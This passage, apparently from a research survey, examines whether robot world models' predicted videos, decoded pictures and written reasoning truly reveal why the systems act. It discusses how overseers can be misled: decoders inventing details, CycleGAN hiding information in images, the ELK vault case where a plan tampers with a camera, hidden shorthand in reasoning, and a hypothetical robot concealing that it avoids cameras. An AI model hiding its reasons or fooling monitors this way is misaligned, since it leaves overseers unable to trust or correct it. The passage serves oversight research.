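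But the damage from reversal doesn't prove that the robot was following the future it generated. A reversed future is unlike anything in normal training, and the network may just have handled it badly. Tang and colleagues report how much the actions changed, not whether the robot moved in the direction that the reversed future showed. The same problem arises with written reasoning. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), changing "grasp" to "release" in a robot's text altered 18.8% of its gripper commands, but replacing the text with gibberish altered 22.2%, so the robot depended on the text without following it.

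### Erasing a forecast that nobody drew

Fast-WAM generates no future when it acts, but its training might still have taught it to use a forecast internally. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two steps. The first was to train simple linear models to predict how the scene would change from the features in Fast-WAM's video network. These predictions were more accurate than those from a version without video training, especially in the deeper layers, so the network contained information about the future.

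Wang and colleagues' second step was to remove that information and test whether the robot's behavior changed. They identified the directions in the features that encode the future, meaning the combinations of numbers from which a linear model could decode it. They set aside changes that the robot's actions and position already explained. They then erased those directions, four layers at a time, from the features that the action part receives, and left the video network unchanged. For comparison, they erased the same number of random directions.

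They measured the effect as

δ = change in actions after erasure / change in actions from a new random start

A δ of 1 means that the erasure changed the actions as much as running the model again with different noise would.

| Layers | δ, future erased | δ, random directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 14–17 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| 18–21 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 22–25 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 26–29 | 1.06 | 0.90 |

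Wang and colleagues describe the two columns as nearly indistinguishable and conclude that the action part barely reads the information about the future. "Barely" is fair, but the effect of erasing the future is larger in every row, and almost twice as large in layers 18 to 21. The design could also underestimate how much of this information the action part uses. The action part reads from all 30 of the model's layers, so erasing the information from four leaves 26 that might still supply it. The test also excludes changes that the robot's own actions explain, so it can't detect whether the robot uses a forecast of where its own arm will be.

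The same test does detect use of the predicted future when a model relies on it more. Wang and colleagues built RelayWAM by adding a small set of layers that extract predictive information and pass it directly to the action part. Erasing the future from RelayWAM's features changed its actions markedly, with most of the effect in layers 12 to 20. RelayWAM succeeded in 72.0% of LIBERO-Plus trials, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM. Video training added 15.6 points to a model with the extra layers but only 5.2 to one without them, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving the action part a way to use what the video part has learned.

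Neither robot generates a video while it acts. If an engineer later had Fast-WAM's video part generate the future it expected at some moment, the video would be based on information that had little influence on the robot's movement. An overseer might see a door swinging open in the video and conclude that the robot turned to avoid it, when the door had hardly affected the action part. A video from RelayWAM would be a better guide to what influenced the robot's movement, though it too would be generated separately from the action.

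This also helps reconcile the studies. In familiar scenes, the current frame is usually enough, and neither generating a future nor reading one makes much difference. In unfamiliar scenes, forecasts help, but the action part needs a way to access them. Future positions filled with noise can provide that access, as can RelayWAM's extra layers. None of these results requires a finished video, and none shows that the details a person would notice in one are those that determined the robot's actions.

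### Replacing one future with another

A robot may also rely on its forecasts only at some moments. In *Learning to Use Imagination*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran 500 trials on a real robot, covering five tasks such as handing over a plate and packing objects. They compared a WAM whose action part had access to the predicted future with one whose action part didn't. Without access, a larger share of the robot's failures happened while it was searching for an object or approaching it, whereas failures with access happened more often during contact, such as grasping and placing.

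Shares of failures are hard to interpret, because when a robot fails less at one stage, the other stages automatically make up a larger share of its failures. But Zhu and colleagues also disturbed different parts of the predicted future directly. Disturbing the middle and distant future did the most harm during the search and approach, while the near future mattered more during grasping, placing and handovers. An overseer who wants to know why the tray-carrying robot turned towards the hall should therefore test the forecast at the moment the robot turned. A test while it was gripping the tray could give the opposite answer.

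The most useful test would replace the robot's predicted future with a different but equally realistic one. When the robot generates a video of the hall, an engineer could substitute a video of the kitchen and keep the camera image, the instruction and the random noise the same. Unlike adding noise or reversing the video, this would change only the predicted future and leave the video intact. If the robot went through the kitchen, it would be following the video. If it still took the hall, it probably either generated the video alongside its action without using it, or gave more weight to the current frame. None of the studies above reports such a test.

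A robot that passed this test would not have revealed its reason. Like a written decision to take the hall, the video could control the route even if the robot had generated it because of the kitchen camera. The overseer would still need to find out why the robot generated that video.

That would be easier than testing the robot itself, because the engineer could edit the current camera image instead of changing the kitchen, then generate the video again from the same noise. Each run would take seconds, and the robot wouldn't have to carry a tray of full glasses across a wet kitchen. If the video is only a second output alongside the robot's actions, the engineer would have to make the same edits and compare the actions, because the video could show the robot crossing the kitchen while the robot still went through the hall.

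## What a realistic rendering can leave out or get wrong

An engineer who edits the camera image and regenerates the video has to trust that the new video shows what the robot's network now predicts. It might not, because a decoder can turn a correct prediction into a misleading picture. For an overseer who wants to know the robot's reasons, a misleading picture is worse than a false prediction. If the network wrongly predicts a dry kitchen floor, the robot acts on that prediction, so a video of a dry floor helps to explain why it went that way. If the network predicts a wet floor and the decoder draws a dry one, the same video suggests the wrong reason.

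### Detail that the latent state doesn't contain

The latent state for the hall might fix the robot's position but contain nothing about whether a vase stands on the side table. The decoder still has to draw the table with or without one. If it learned by minimising squared error, it should average the possibilities, as a denoising network does, so a vase that was there in 30% of the matching images appears faintly. Engineers who want realistic pictures train the decoder to produce one plausible image instead of the average. It then draws a sharp vase in about 30% of its pictures and an empty table in the rest. Each picture looks better than the average, but it no longer shows the viewer that the latent state lacked information about the vase.

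In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) describe a decoder that probably added an object missing from the model's latent states. They first trained a robot model without a decoder on six simulated tasks, each with moving distractors that had no effect on the task. A simple linear readout of the latent states recovered an average of 80% of the variation in the positions of the robot and objects, but none of the variation in the positions of the distractors. They then trained a decoder on the finished model. In a block-lifting task, some of its pictures showed a distractor box in the wrong place, which they believe the decoder made up. The latent states may still have held some information about the distractors, because a linear readout can miss information stored in a more complicated form. Still, an overseer who saw the box might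 conclude that the robot was steering around it.

Drawing many pictures from one latent state exposes details that the decoder invented. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, built a decoder that starts from random noise and produces a different image each time. They attribute whatever stays the same across the images to the representation and whatever varies to the decoder. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) applies this test to a predictor's output, as an overseer of a robot would need to do. If a vase appears in six of 20 pictures, the robot's prediction doesn't specify whether the vase is there.

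A detail that stays the same across the pictures is weaker evidence about the latent state than one that varies. If every hall in the decoder's training images had a carpet, all 20 pictures will have one even if the latent state contains nothing about carpets. The engineer can check by encoding a photograph of a hall without a carpet and seeing whether the decoder adds one.

### Small objects and unfamiliar rooms

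A ball five pixels across covers about 0.05% of a frame of 224 by 224 pixels. Leaving it out barely increases a decoder's average error, even if the ball decides the game. A decoder could omit a security camera on a kitchen wall about as easily. *IntPhys 2* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's Cosmos lost a small ball when reconstructing video in which the ball was still visible. The researchers suspect that Cosmos's compression discards small objects, but call this speculative.

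*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds support for this explanation. The researchers let an outside controller play inside the world models of five agents that had learned the video game Pong. Balls and paddles vanished, and balls reversed direction for no reason. Adding a penalty for errors in the part of the image around the ball improved the generated videos of three of the five models.

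When the agents' own policies played inside the same models, the videos looked consistent. A world model is trained mostly on what its agent usually does, so it may be least reliable about the options the agent avoids. This is a problem for an overseer who wants to know why the tray-carrying robot rejected the kitchen. The video of the hall could be accurate while the video of the kitchen, where the robot seldom goes, is mostly guesswork.

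*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) reports that a model given a maze with an unfamiliar layout can reconstruct the player and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from its training. Its predictions then follow those walls. Hansen and Wang attribute such errors mainly to gaps in the training data. The squared error of their model's reconstructions was roughly a hundred times as large on ten new tasks as on familiar ones, and the difference nearly disappeared after further training with 50 recorded episodes per task.

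The model may represent the walls wrongly, or the decoder may have drawn them wrongly from a correct representation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) partly distinguishes these cases by decoding both the predicted latent state and the encoding of the frame that actually followed. If only the picture decoded from the prediction is wrong, the error is in the prediction. If both pictures are wrong, the error is in the encoder or the decoder, and telling which requires a separate readout of the latent state.

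*LePlanner* (2026) interprets decoded pictures according to the quality of the decoder. Its decoder for a simple two-room maze reproduced new frames almost perfectly, so the paper attributes errors in those pictures to the world model. Its decoder for a block-pushing task could show where the block was, but the paper warns against treating the blur in its pictures as evidence about the world model.

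Even a good decoder can mislead, because each clip shows only one outcome. If the risk of a spill is 10% in the kitchen, the overseer needs 22 independent clips for a 90% chance of seeing at least one spill. If the risk is 2% in the hall, the overseer needs 114. Hansen and Wang measured how much their model's predictions differed when only the random noise changed. Greater disagreement went with larger errors (a correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude), so storing several samples also helps to show when a video is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that a video is reliable, because every sample can contain the same mistake.

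### Information that people can't see

A generated image can also contain more than a viewer notices. CycleGAN, an image-translation method from 2017, trains two networks together. In one application, the first network turned aerial photographs into street maps and the second turned the maps back into photographs. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) reports that the restored photographs included details that weren't visible in the maps. For example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back exactly, although the roof looked plain grey in the map.

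The first network had learned to store the dots in faint, fine-grained variations of the grey, and the second had learned to read them. Nobody had designed this code. Training rewarded restoring the original photograph accurately, and since many different photographs fit the same map, the missing detail had to be stored somewhere. Random noise of about 1% of the brightness range, or ordinary JPEG compression, was enough to ruin the restored photograph.

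Researchers later used the effect on purpose. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey of methods for hiding messages in images, includes schemes built on CycleGAN.

The finding weakens an otherwise sensible check on decoders. Hansen and Wang decode a predicted latent state ẑ, encode the resulting picture again and measure how much has changed:

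u = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

A small u shows that the encoder can recover the information from the picture. CycleGAN's maps would do well on a check like this, even though a person would see no dots in them. To test for this, an engineer could compress the picture slightly before encoding it again. If u rises much more than it does for real frames compressed the same way, the picture may depend on detail too faint for people to see.

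A robot is most likely to develop a hidden code like CycleGAN's if one training process rewards both the network that makes the images and the network that reads them. *OpenWAM* trains its action stage on recorded video, which contains no hidden code for that stage to learn. Tang and colleagues' robots hardly changed their actions when heavy noise corrupted the predicted future, so they probably didn't depend on anything as fragile as CycleGAN's code. However, Tang and colleagues added the noise to latent states, not pixels.

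### The diamond in the vault

Even a perfect decoder leaves out whatever the camera wouldn't record. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a proposed plan. The system searches for plans whose predicted videos people would rate highly. Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to understand, so people can judge them only by the videos.

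Under one plan, the locks hold and the diamond stays on its pedestal. Under another, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing one. The predicted videos are identical, and both correctly forecast what the camera will show. To make the second forecast, however, the predictor must have represented the tampering in some form. The overseer needs to know about the tampering, but the video doesn't show it. The search adds to the danger because it favors plans whose videos look good. If tampering with the camera is easier than stopping the thief, the search will tend to find plans that involve tampering.

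Christiano and colleagues think it is worth installing more sensors, including cameras that watch one another, and this may well be enough for a robot that predicts a second of arm movement. But the search would then favour plans that fool all the sensors together, and a sufficiently capable system might find one. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

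They prefer to ask the predictor directly. An engineer adds a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple cases whose answers they know. But two very different reporters would get every training question right. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. They disagree only when the video fools people, and the training data contain no such cases. If people mislabel some training cases, the human simulator even scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

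Harder training cases help only up to a point. A person could operate the vault, trick the observers and then label the case truthfully. Suppose people could think of 100 software flaws, and the operator exploits number 9 while the observers check only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copied the observers would get this case wrong, but one that checked all 100 flaws would get it right and still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues point out that this might take far more computation than training the predictor did. The most accurate model of the vault might also contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

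These arguments show only that training could produce the wrong reporter. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, and they grant that direct translation may be the most natural way for a network to answer. In a follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and proposes looking for unusual mechanisms behind a prediction, which might let an overseer detect tampering without relying on the reporter's answer.

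### Whether a generated future responds to its causes

The vault's predictor is assumed to be excellent. Today's video models are much worse, and their realism makes their errors easy to miss. Videos of the same car braking hard and braking gently can both look perfect, even if the car stops at the same spot in each.

*What-If World* (Cai, Song et al., 2026) tested nine video models on 319 such pairs. Each pair has one starting frame, taken from real footage of driving or a robot arm, and two text prompts that differ in one physical detail. An AI judge assessed each video separately and then compared the two videos in each pair. It agreed with people on 82% of decisions, about as often as people agreed with one another. The table gives pass rates for four of the models.

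| Model | Physics, each video alone | Physics, pair compared | Outcomes differ as they should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | 70.5% | 42.6% | 45.1% |
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 69.7% | 40.1% | 44.8% |
| Seedance 2.0 (ByteDance) | 74.0% | 28.8% | 32.0% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 (Tencent) | 64.4% | 12.2% | 10.7% |

The best overall score for pairs was 51.7%, but that average includes a check that the background stayed the same, which was the easiest check for nearly every model. Outcomes differed correctly in 40.4% of pairs that varied force or speed, 14.2% of those that varied surface friction and 7.4% of those that varied an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond mainly to visible differences. The wet kitchen floor is a hazard because it reduces friction, so a realistic clip of the robot crossing it safely would be poor evidence that the crossing is safe.

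Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, studied chains of events, such as rows of falling dominoes, in 50 simulated scenes. They deleted, moved or resized an object or changed its mass, then reran the simulator to see which motion should change. Across 225 pairs of scenes, all nine models tested did poorly at making the right changes and also disturbed motion that should have stayed the same. The best overlap with the simulator on that unaffected motion was only about 0.25 to 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. Some pairs of videos were nearly identical despite a change that should have mattered.

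Part of this comes from a more basic weakness. Even in the unaltered scenes, the average overlap was 0.194 for where things moved and 0.043 when the timing also had to match. Li and colleagues identified the earliest error in each of 90 videos. In 84.4% of them, it was an inconsistent scene or an event that never happened, so the models often failed before cause and effect became relevant. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) describes a clearer causal error, in which a ball hangs in the air for several frames after its support has disappeared.

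Both benchmarks test general video models that follow text prompts, and a model trained on a robot's actions might do better. When Hansen and Wang gave one such model the wrong actions on new tasks, its prediction error was only 1.12 times as large as with the right actions, so the model was nearly ignoring the actions. After training on 50 episodes of human play per task, the ratio rose to 2.42. Before that training, a clip labelled "what would have happened in the kitchen" could have looked much the same whatever the robot did there.

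The conclusion an overseer should draw from the clip depends on whose predictions it shows. If the robot chose its route using a predictor in which wet floors make no difference, the risk of slipping can't have been its reason, and the clip correctly shows this. If someone made the clip afterwards with a separate video model, it shows only what that model failed to learn.

### Whether an edit to the latent state lasts

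An engineer could edit the latent state instead of the camera image, for example to make the robot represent the kitchen floor as dry. A rendered frame might then show a dry floor, but the floor could be wet again a few predictions later. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how long such edits last in three world models, each on three simulated tasks. They edited a model's internal activations while it produced one frame, then let it continue on its own for eight steps.

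The reference edit copied in the activations the model would have had if given the real frame. In one platform game, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit, so about a third of the gain remained. The edit improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, but the benefit shrank over time in five of them.

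An engineer who wants to know what the robot would do if the floor were dry usually has no such reference and has to learn an edit from examples. Yao and colleagues tried ten methods in 90 combinations. Most had small effects, and 25 helped on the data used to select them but did harm on new data.

The edits also persisted in different places. In DIAMOND, which generates each frame from the previous four, the effect passed mainly through the newest frame, so a viewer can see the image that carries it forward. In DreamerV3, the effect passed through the memory hₜ and not the current encoding zₜ, so an engineer who checked only zₜ would miss it.

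If the robot still takes the hall after such an edit, the wet floor may not have been its reason, or the edit may have faded before the robot chose a route. Decoding every later step would help distinguish these explanations. Yao and colleagues measured the accuracy of predictions, not whether any agent changed its decision.

### The same faults in words

A chain of thought needs no decoder, because the overseer reads the same text that the model uses to generate the next word. Overseers lose this advantage when developers release only a summary of the reasoning, as they do for many newer models. A summary can omit a short remark about a camera, just as a decoder can omit a small ball, and it can hide a gap in the reasoning.

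When a language model fills a gap with a plausible reason, readers can't tell from the fluent sentence that the reason was made up, just as they can't tell from a sharp picture that a detail was. Text can also hide information, for example in a private shorthand such as "k7". Paraphrasing the text before the model continues would test for this, as compression would for an image. If the decision changes although the meaning hasn't, the original wording may have carried information that readers couldn't see.

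Words convey uncertainty better than rendered clips do. The phrase "a one in ten chance of a spill" replaces dozens of clips, though the figure may be wrong. An edit to text also lasts, while an edit to a latent state can fade. If someone writes "the floor is dry" into the agent's reasoning, the sentence stays in the model's input word for word, though the model may still ignore it.

In the vault example, the system could write that someone will tamper with the camera, which the picture can't show. But it might not write this, which is the same problem as with the two reporters, since both answer in words. If people reward the statements they believe, "The diamond is safe" earns the same reward whether the diamond is on its pedestal or the thief has fooled everyone watching.

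## Reasoning that mixes words and pictures

An overseer who doesn't fully trust either record might ask the tray-carrying robot for both. The robot could write "The kitchen floor is wet", draw the kitchen as it expects to find it, add "I'd slip there" and set off down the hall. Some models already alternate between text and images like this before they answer. An engineer can compare the two media directly by altering the words or the picture within a single piece of reasoning and seeing which change affects the answer.

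### Altering the words or the picture

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that answer questions about large, detailed photographs. While reasoning, the models can zoom in on part of the photograph, and the enlarged crop becomes part of the reasoning alongside the text. The models select these pictures rather than imagine them. But a crop, like a rendered future, looks like evidence for what the model does next.

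The researchers measured two effects:

textual effect = accuracy with altered text − accuracy with the original text

visual effect = accuracy with altered crops − accuracy with the original crops

They had another model, GPT-4o, insert mistakes into the text while changing as little as possible. They moved and resized each crop to show a different part of the photograph, with almost no overlap with the original crop. They altered only one medium at a time. The table gives the effects in percentage points on V* Bench, which asks about small objects, and HR-Bench, which uses very high-resolution images.

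| Model and effect | V* Bench | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, textual | −13.09 | −13.25 | −9.00 |
| DeepEyes, visual | −1.05 | −0.75 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, textual | −8.20 | −4.51 | −3.16 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, visual | −1.64 | −0.14 | −0.55 |

All the textual effects in the table are statistically significant, and none of the visual effects are. The crops clearly contributed little to the answers, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between text and images. An inserted mistake gives the model false information, whereas a crop of the wrong area may contain nothing relevant. The model still has the whole photograph, so a bad crop removes only a second copy of the evidence. A fairer test would edit the crop to contradict the photograph, for example by turning a red umbrella blue.

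Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded the models for zooming in whether or not the crop showed anything useful. GPT-4o judged that only 26% of Pixel-Reasoner's crops on V* Bench supported the model's answer. The researchers then trained a similar model with an extra reward for small crops that let a separate model answer the question, and 61% of the new model's crops supported its answer.

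The visual effect on V* Bench also grew, to −3.66 points, and became significant, though on HR-Bench it remained small and uncertain. The textual effect on V* Bench grew to −17.80 points. Although the new reward made the crops much better evidence for a reader, text still mattered about five times as much as the crops on that benchmark, the same ratio as for Pixel-Reasoner.

### Hiding a generated image from the answer

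In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) studied images that a model generates itself. The model receives two overlapping photographs of a room and a question, such as which object is closest to the desk. It generates a panorama that joins the two views, then answers. The researchers mainly used BAGEL, which can both read and generate images.

Standard training teaches the model to produce a good panorama and a correct answer, but nothing requires the answer to depend on the panorama. The researchers checked whether it did with a test called generate-then-blind, in which the model finishes its panorama as usual but cannot use it when answering. The model can still use the photographs and the question.

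After standard training, blinding made little difference. On MMSI-Bench, a set of questions about photographs of real places, it changed accuracy by at most 2 points on each of the six types of question. The model produced the panorama alongside its answer, much like a robot video that has no influence on the robot's movements.

The researchers then changed the training with a method they call View Dropout. It hides half of one photograph from the part of the model's output that gives the answer, but not from the part that generates the panorama, so the answer can be based on the whole room only through the panorama. They introduced the restriction gradually, because the model did worse when it was applied before the model had learned to draw a useful panorama.

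On three of four benchmarks, blinding reduced accuracy more after View Dropout than after standard training. On MMSI-Bench's measurement questions, which involve comparing the two views, accuracy fell by 10.1 points. Measurement is only one of six question types, and chance alone would produce at least one result that strong in six independent tests about one time in seven. The results on the other benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation. View Dropout also raised average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of photographs from 37.6% to 40.0%, and by a similar amount in a second model.

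Measuring attention, the weights that set how much a network draws on each part of its input, instead of running the blinding test would have been misleading here. On one benchmark, the panorama received 63.6% of the answer's attention to images after standard training and 65.2% after View Dropout. Attention was high in both cases, even though blinding the standard-trained model had made little difference.

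View Dropout also doesn't make the panoramas accurate. Yang and colleagues found that correct panoramas raised a separate model's accuracy by 10.8 points, while those BAGEL generated after View Dropout left that model's overall accuracy unchanged. A picture doesn't have to be accurate to help explain a model's answer, but the model does have to rely on it. Blinding hides the whole panorama, so it doesn't show which details the model used.

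### Pictures that matter without helping

A picture can influence a model without improving its answers. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured separately whether pictures influenced a model and whether they improved its answers, using 1,200 problems and four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model could ask for an edit to the problem's image, such as a line across a diagram or a box around an object, and a separate program drew the edit and returned the new image.

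Each model worked under four conditions: it reasoned only in text, requested edits but received none, received the edits it requested, or received plausible but wrong edits. Usefulness is the gain from a correct picture, and dependence is the loss from a wrong one. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models.

| Problems | Text only | Edits requested but not drawn | Requested edits drawn | Wrong edits drawn |
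|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams and puzzles | 47.5% | 44.5% | 43.0% | 42.9% |
| Three-dimensional scenes | 63.4% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Real-world scenes | 39.1% | 38.9% | 38.8% | 38.4% |

In three-dimensional scenes, the requested edits barely helped, but wrong ones lowered accuracy by more than 13 points. Someone who compared only the first and third columns would conclude that the pictures didn't matter. The requested edits helped so little partly because the drawing program often made mistakes. A judge model rated nearly all the requests as relevant, but gave the drawings an average of only about 0.6 out of 1 for matching them.

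Average accuracy can also hide dependence. Wrong edits changed the answer in 33% to 54% of problems, depending on the model, even where accuracy hardly changed. Some of those answers might have changed on a second run anyway. But a changed choice can matter to an overseer even when it doesn't affect success. For example, the tray-carrying robot can deliver the drinks by either route.

The judge also scored how much the text after each edit used information from the new image. In three-dimensional scenes, this score was a fair guide to the picture's influence on the answer. Wrong edits caused a drop of 3.5 points where the text had shown no use of the correct picture, and 15.5 points where it had shown full use. In the other two groups of problems, the link between the score and the picture's influence was weak or irregular, so a remark like "as the picture shows" isn't reliable evidence that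 the picture affected the answer.

### The medium or the training

In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) designed five kinds of puzzle that people would naturally solve by picturing each step. In one, based on the game Rush Hour, other vehicles must move out of the way so that a red car can leave a crowded car park. The researchers placed the vehicles at odd angles so that a model couldn't easily turn the scene into a grid of letters.

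Models that generated images as they reasoned did no better overall than models that wrote only text, and often did worse. Their pictures contained errors, which accumulated from step to step. The researchers therefore replaced the generated pictures with correct ones. On a puzzle about fitting shapes into an outline, accuracy rose far above that of the text-only models. With correct pictures, the image-generating models only matched their text-only counterparts on two folding puzzles, and often did no better than chance on the remaining puzzles.

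Given the exact coordinates of every vehicle in text, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 solved Rush Hour about as well as people did from pictures, so the models could reason about the problem. These models all date from 2025, and newer ones may make better use of images.

View Dropout is the best evidence that when a model ignores a picture, its training matters more than the picture itself. A change in training made the model depend on its panorama, even though the model, the photographs and the type of panorama stayed the same. If models were unable to use pictures in their reasoning, blinding would have remained harmless. Reasoning in words had no automatic advantage on this task either. Yang and colleagues also trained BAGEL to write out its reasoning before answering, and it scored 32.7% on unfamiliar photographs, below the 35.1% it reached by answering directly. They suspect the written examples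 were too inconsistent to learn from.

The problem is more likely with pictures because they often repeat what is already in the input. Unlike the warehouse agent's note that three boxes remain, a crop of a photograph adds little to what the model already has, so training is unlikely to teach the model to use it. View Dropout addresses this by removing part of the original input. Predicted video poses a similar problem in robots, which can often act on the current camera image alone.

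Pictures in a model's reasoning therefore seem to be unfaithful mainly because training lets the model succeed without them, which is easy when the pictures duplicate the input. This conclusion would be firmer if someone trained a model on words and pictures that carried the same information, then corrupted both to the same degree.

### Checking a written plan against its predicted results

Even when a robot's written plan is right, its movements may not carry the plan out. A robot might write that it will pick up the soup and then take the cream cheese. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, compare the plan with predicted pictures before the robot moves:

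1. The robot writes the next step of its plan, such as "pick up the soup".
2. Its policy proposes ten different sequences of movements for that step.
3. Copies of the simulator play out each sequence and produce an image of how it ends.
4. GPT-4o receives the sentence, an image from the start of the task and the predicted final image. It answers whether the result fulfils the plan.
5. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

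The method succeeded on 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, its success rate was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, it succeeded in 45% of trials, over 17 percentage points more than the next best method. The method can't help when all ten proposals are bad.

The check also makes the plan more informative to an overseer, because the text now helps determine which movements the robot carries out. Without such a check, a robot's movements may not depend on its text. If the engineer keeps the sequences that failed, the overseer can also see which options were rejected and the fault in each, such as ending with the wrong item in the gripper. These records don't show which other sequences would have passed, since the robot takes the first success instead of comparing several.

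Wu and colleagues call the mismatch between plan and movement a lack of faithfulness. They test whether the robot does what it wrote, not whether it wrote its real reason. The tray-carrying robot could write "take the hall because the kitchen floor is wet" and fulfil that plan by crossing the hall, even if it was avoiding the camera. The judge might not even notice the route, because it gets only the first and last images, and a robot standing in the dining room looks the same whichever way it came.

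The predictions in these experiments were also unusually good, because they came from copies of the simulator the robot acted in. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital replica of its surroundings, and a realistic but wrong prediction could lead it to approve the wrong movement.

### Cars that draw the future and cars that write causes

Self-driving research has developed both kinds of record. *FutureSightDrive* (Zeng, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FSDrive, a system that generates a predicted picture of the road ahead and then plans a path from it. The picture includes red lane lines and boxes around other vehicles, so it combines a scene with symbols. *See Tomorrow, Act Today* (2026) extends the idea to eight future frames.

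Zeng and colleagues compared four versions of FSDrive on recorded drives.

| What the model produced before planning | Average distance from the recorded path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 m | 0.58% |
| Text | 0.97 m | 0.53% |
| A future frame and text | 0.98 m | 0.50% |
| A future frame with lane lines and boxes | 0.96 m | 0.40% |

The last version had 31% fewer collisions than the first, but that is only about 11 fewer at each moment checked, across about 6,000 test samples. The table also can't show whether the path depended on what was in the frame, since learning to draw the frame could have improved the planning by itself.

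A small demonstration by Zeng and colleagues is more informative. They gave the model the right navigation instruction while it drew the frame and a wrong one while it planned the path. The wrong instruction sent the car badly off course when the model had no frame, but the error was smaller when it had one. This suggests that information from the frame influenced the planned path, but they show only selected examples and don't report how often it worked.

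NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short causal explanation before planning, for example that the car is slowing for a pedestrian at a crossing. Each explanation in its training examples names at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a fixed list of 15, and gives only causes that influenced the decision and that the cameras had already recorded. NVIDIA required the causes to be already recorded because people and programs that label a whole clip can attribute a decision to something that happened after it.

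FSDrive's frame shows the predicted scene but doesn't identify the pedestrian as the reason for slowing down, whereas Alpamayo-R1's sentence gives that reason but may leave out the pedestrian's predicted next move. Neither format has to include the manoeuvre that the car rejected. Alpamayo-R1 is also trained on explanations that people and programs produced by interpreting recorded drives, so it learns to give the reason that a labeller would find convincing.

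Alpamayo-R1 writes an explanation before it plans a path, so the path can draw on the explanation. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning made the two 37% more consistent. But *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that the text had no measurable influence on the path in Alpamayo 1.5, a later version. The researchers inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene, and the model planned nearly identical paths. Good judgement is unlikely to be the only reason. A sensible driver would also ignore an instruction to accelerate towards a pedestrian, but the text had no measurable influence in any of the conditions tested, including when the researchers withheld other inputs.

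*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) adds a test that avoids implausible text. The test removes the object cited in the explanation from the camera image, then has the model produce a new explanation and a new path. For example, if the explanation cites a pedestrian and the car still slows down after the pedestrian is removed, the pedestrian probably wasn't the only reason for slowing.

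### When the words and the picture agree

Suppose the tray-carrying robot writes that the kitchen floor is wet and also draws a wet floor. The agreement between the text and the picture is less convincing than agreement between two independent witnesses, because one network produced both.

Suppose each record is wrong about the floor one time in ten. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so when they agreed, they would be right in 81 of 82 cases, or about 99%. But a network that mistakes polish for water will probably make the same mistake in words and pictures. If both are wrong together 9% of the time, and each is wrong alone 1% of the time, both are right 89% of the time. When they agree, they are right in 89 of 98 cases, or about 91%, so the overseer gains almost nothing over the 90% reliability of a single record.

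Words and pictures can also agree because of the order in which the model produces them. If the robot writes "I'll take the hall" and then draws its future, the drawing may just illustrate the sentence. Training can produce agreement too, because a model rewarded for matching words and pictures can learn to match them without changing how it decides.

More importantly, the words and pictures can both be accurate and still omit the agent's reason. For example, the robot that avoids cameras can write about the wet floor and draw it accurately without revealing that it is avoiding a camera.

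Disagreement between words and pictures is more informative than agreement, as it is between a robot's video and its movements, and it may also be common. Zeller and colleagues extracted the moves from models' image-only solutions to Rush Hour and compared them with the models' text solutions. Even on the easiest level, a model solved about half of its solved puzzles in only one medium. The text and image solutions from Gemini 3's image-generating version disagreed on a larger share of puzzles than those from its weaker predecessor, so better reasoning in text had not made the two agree more often.

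An overseer can get more independent evidence by comparing the robot's sentence with a prediction from a separately trained model, or with what the camera records afterwards. These checks can reveal that a statement about the floor is false, but they can't show whether a true statement played any part in the decision.

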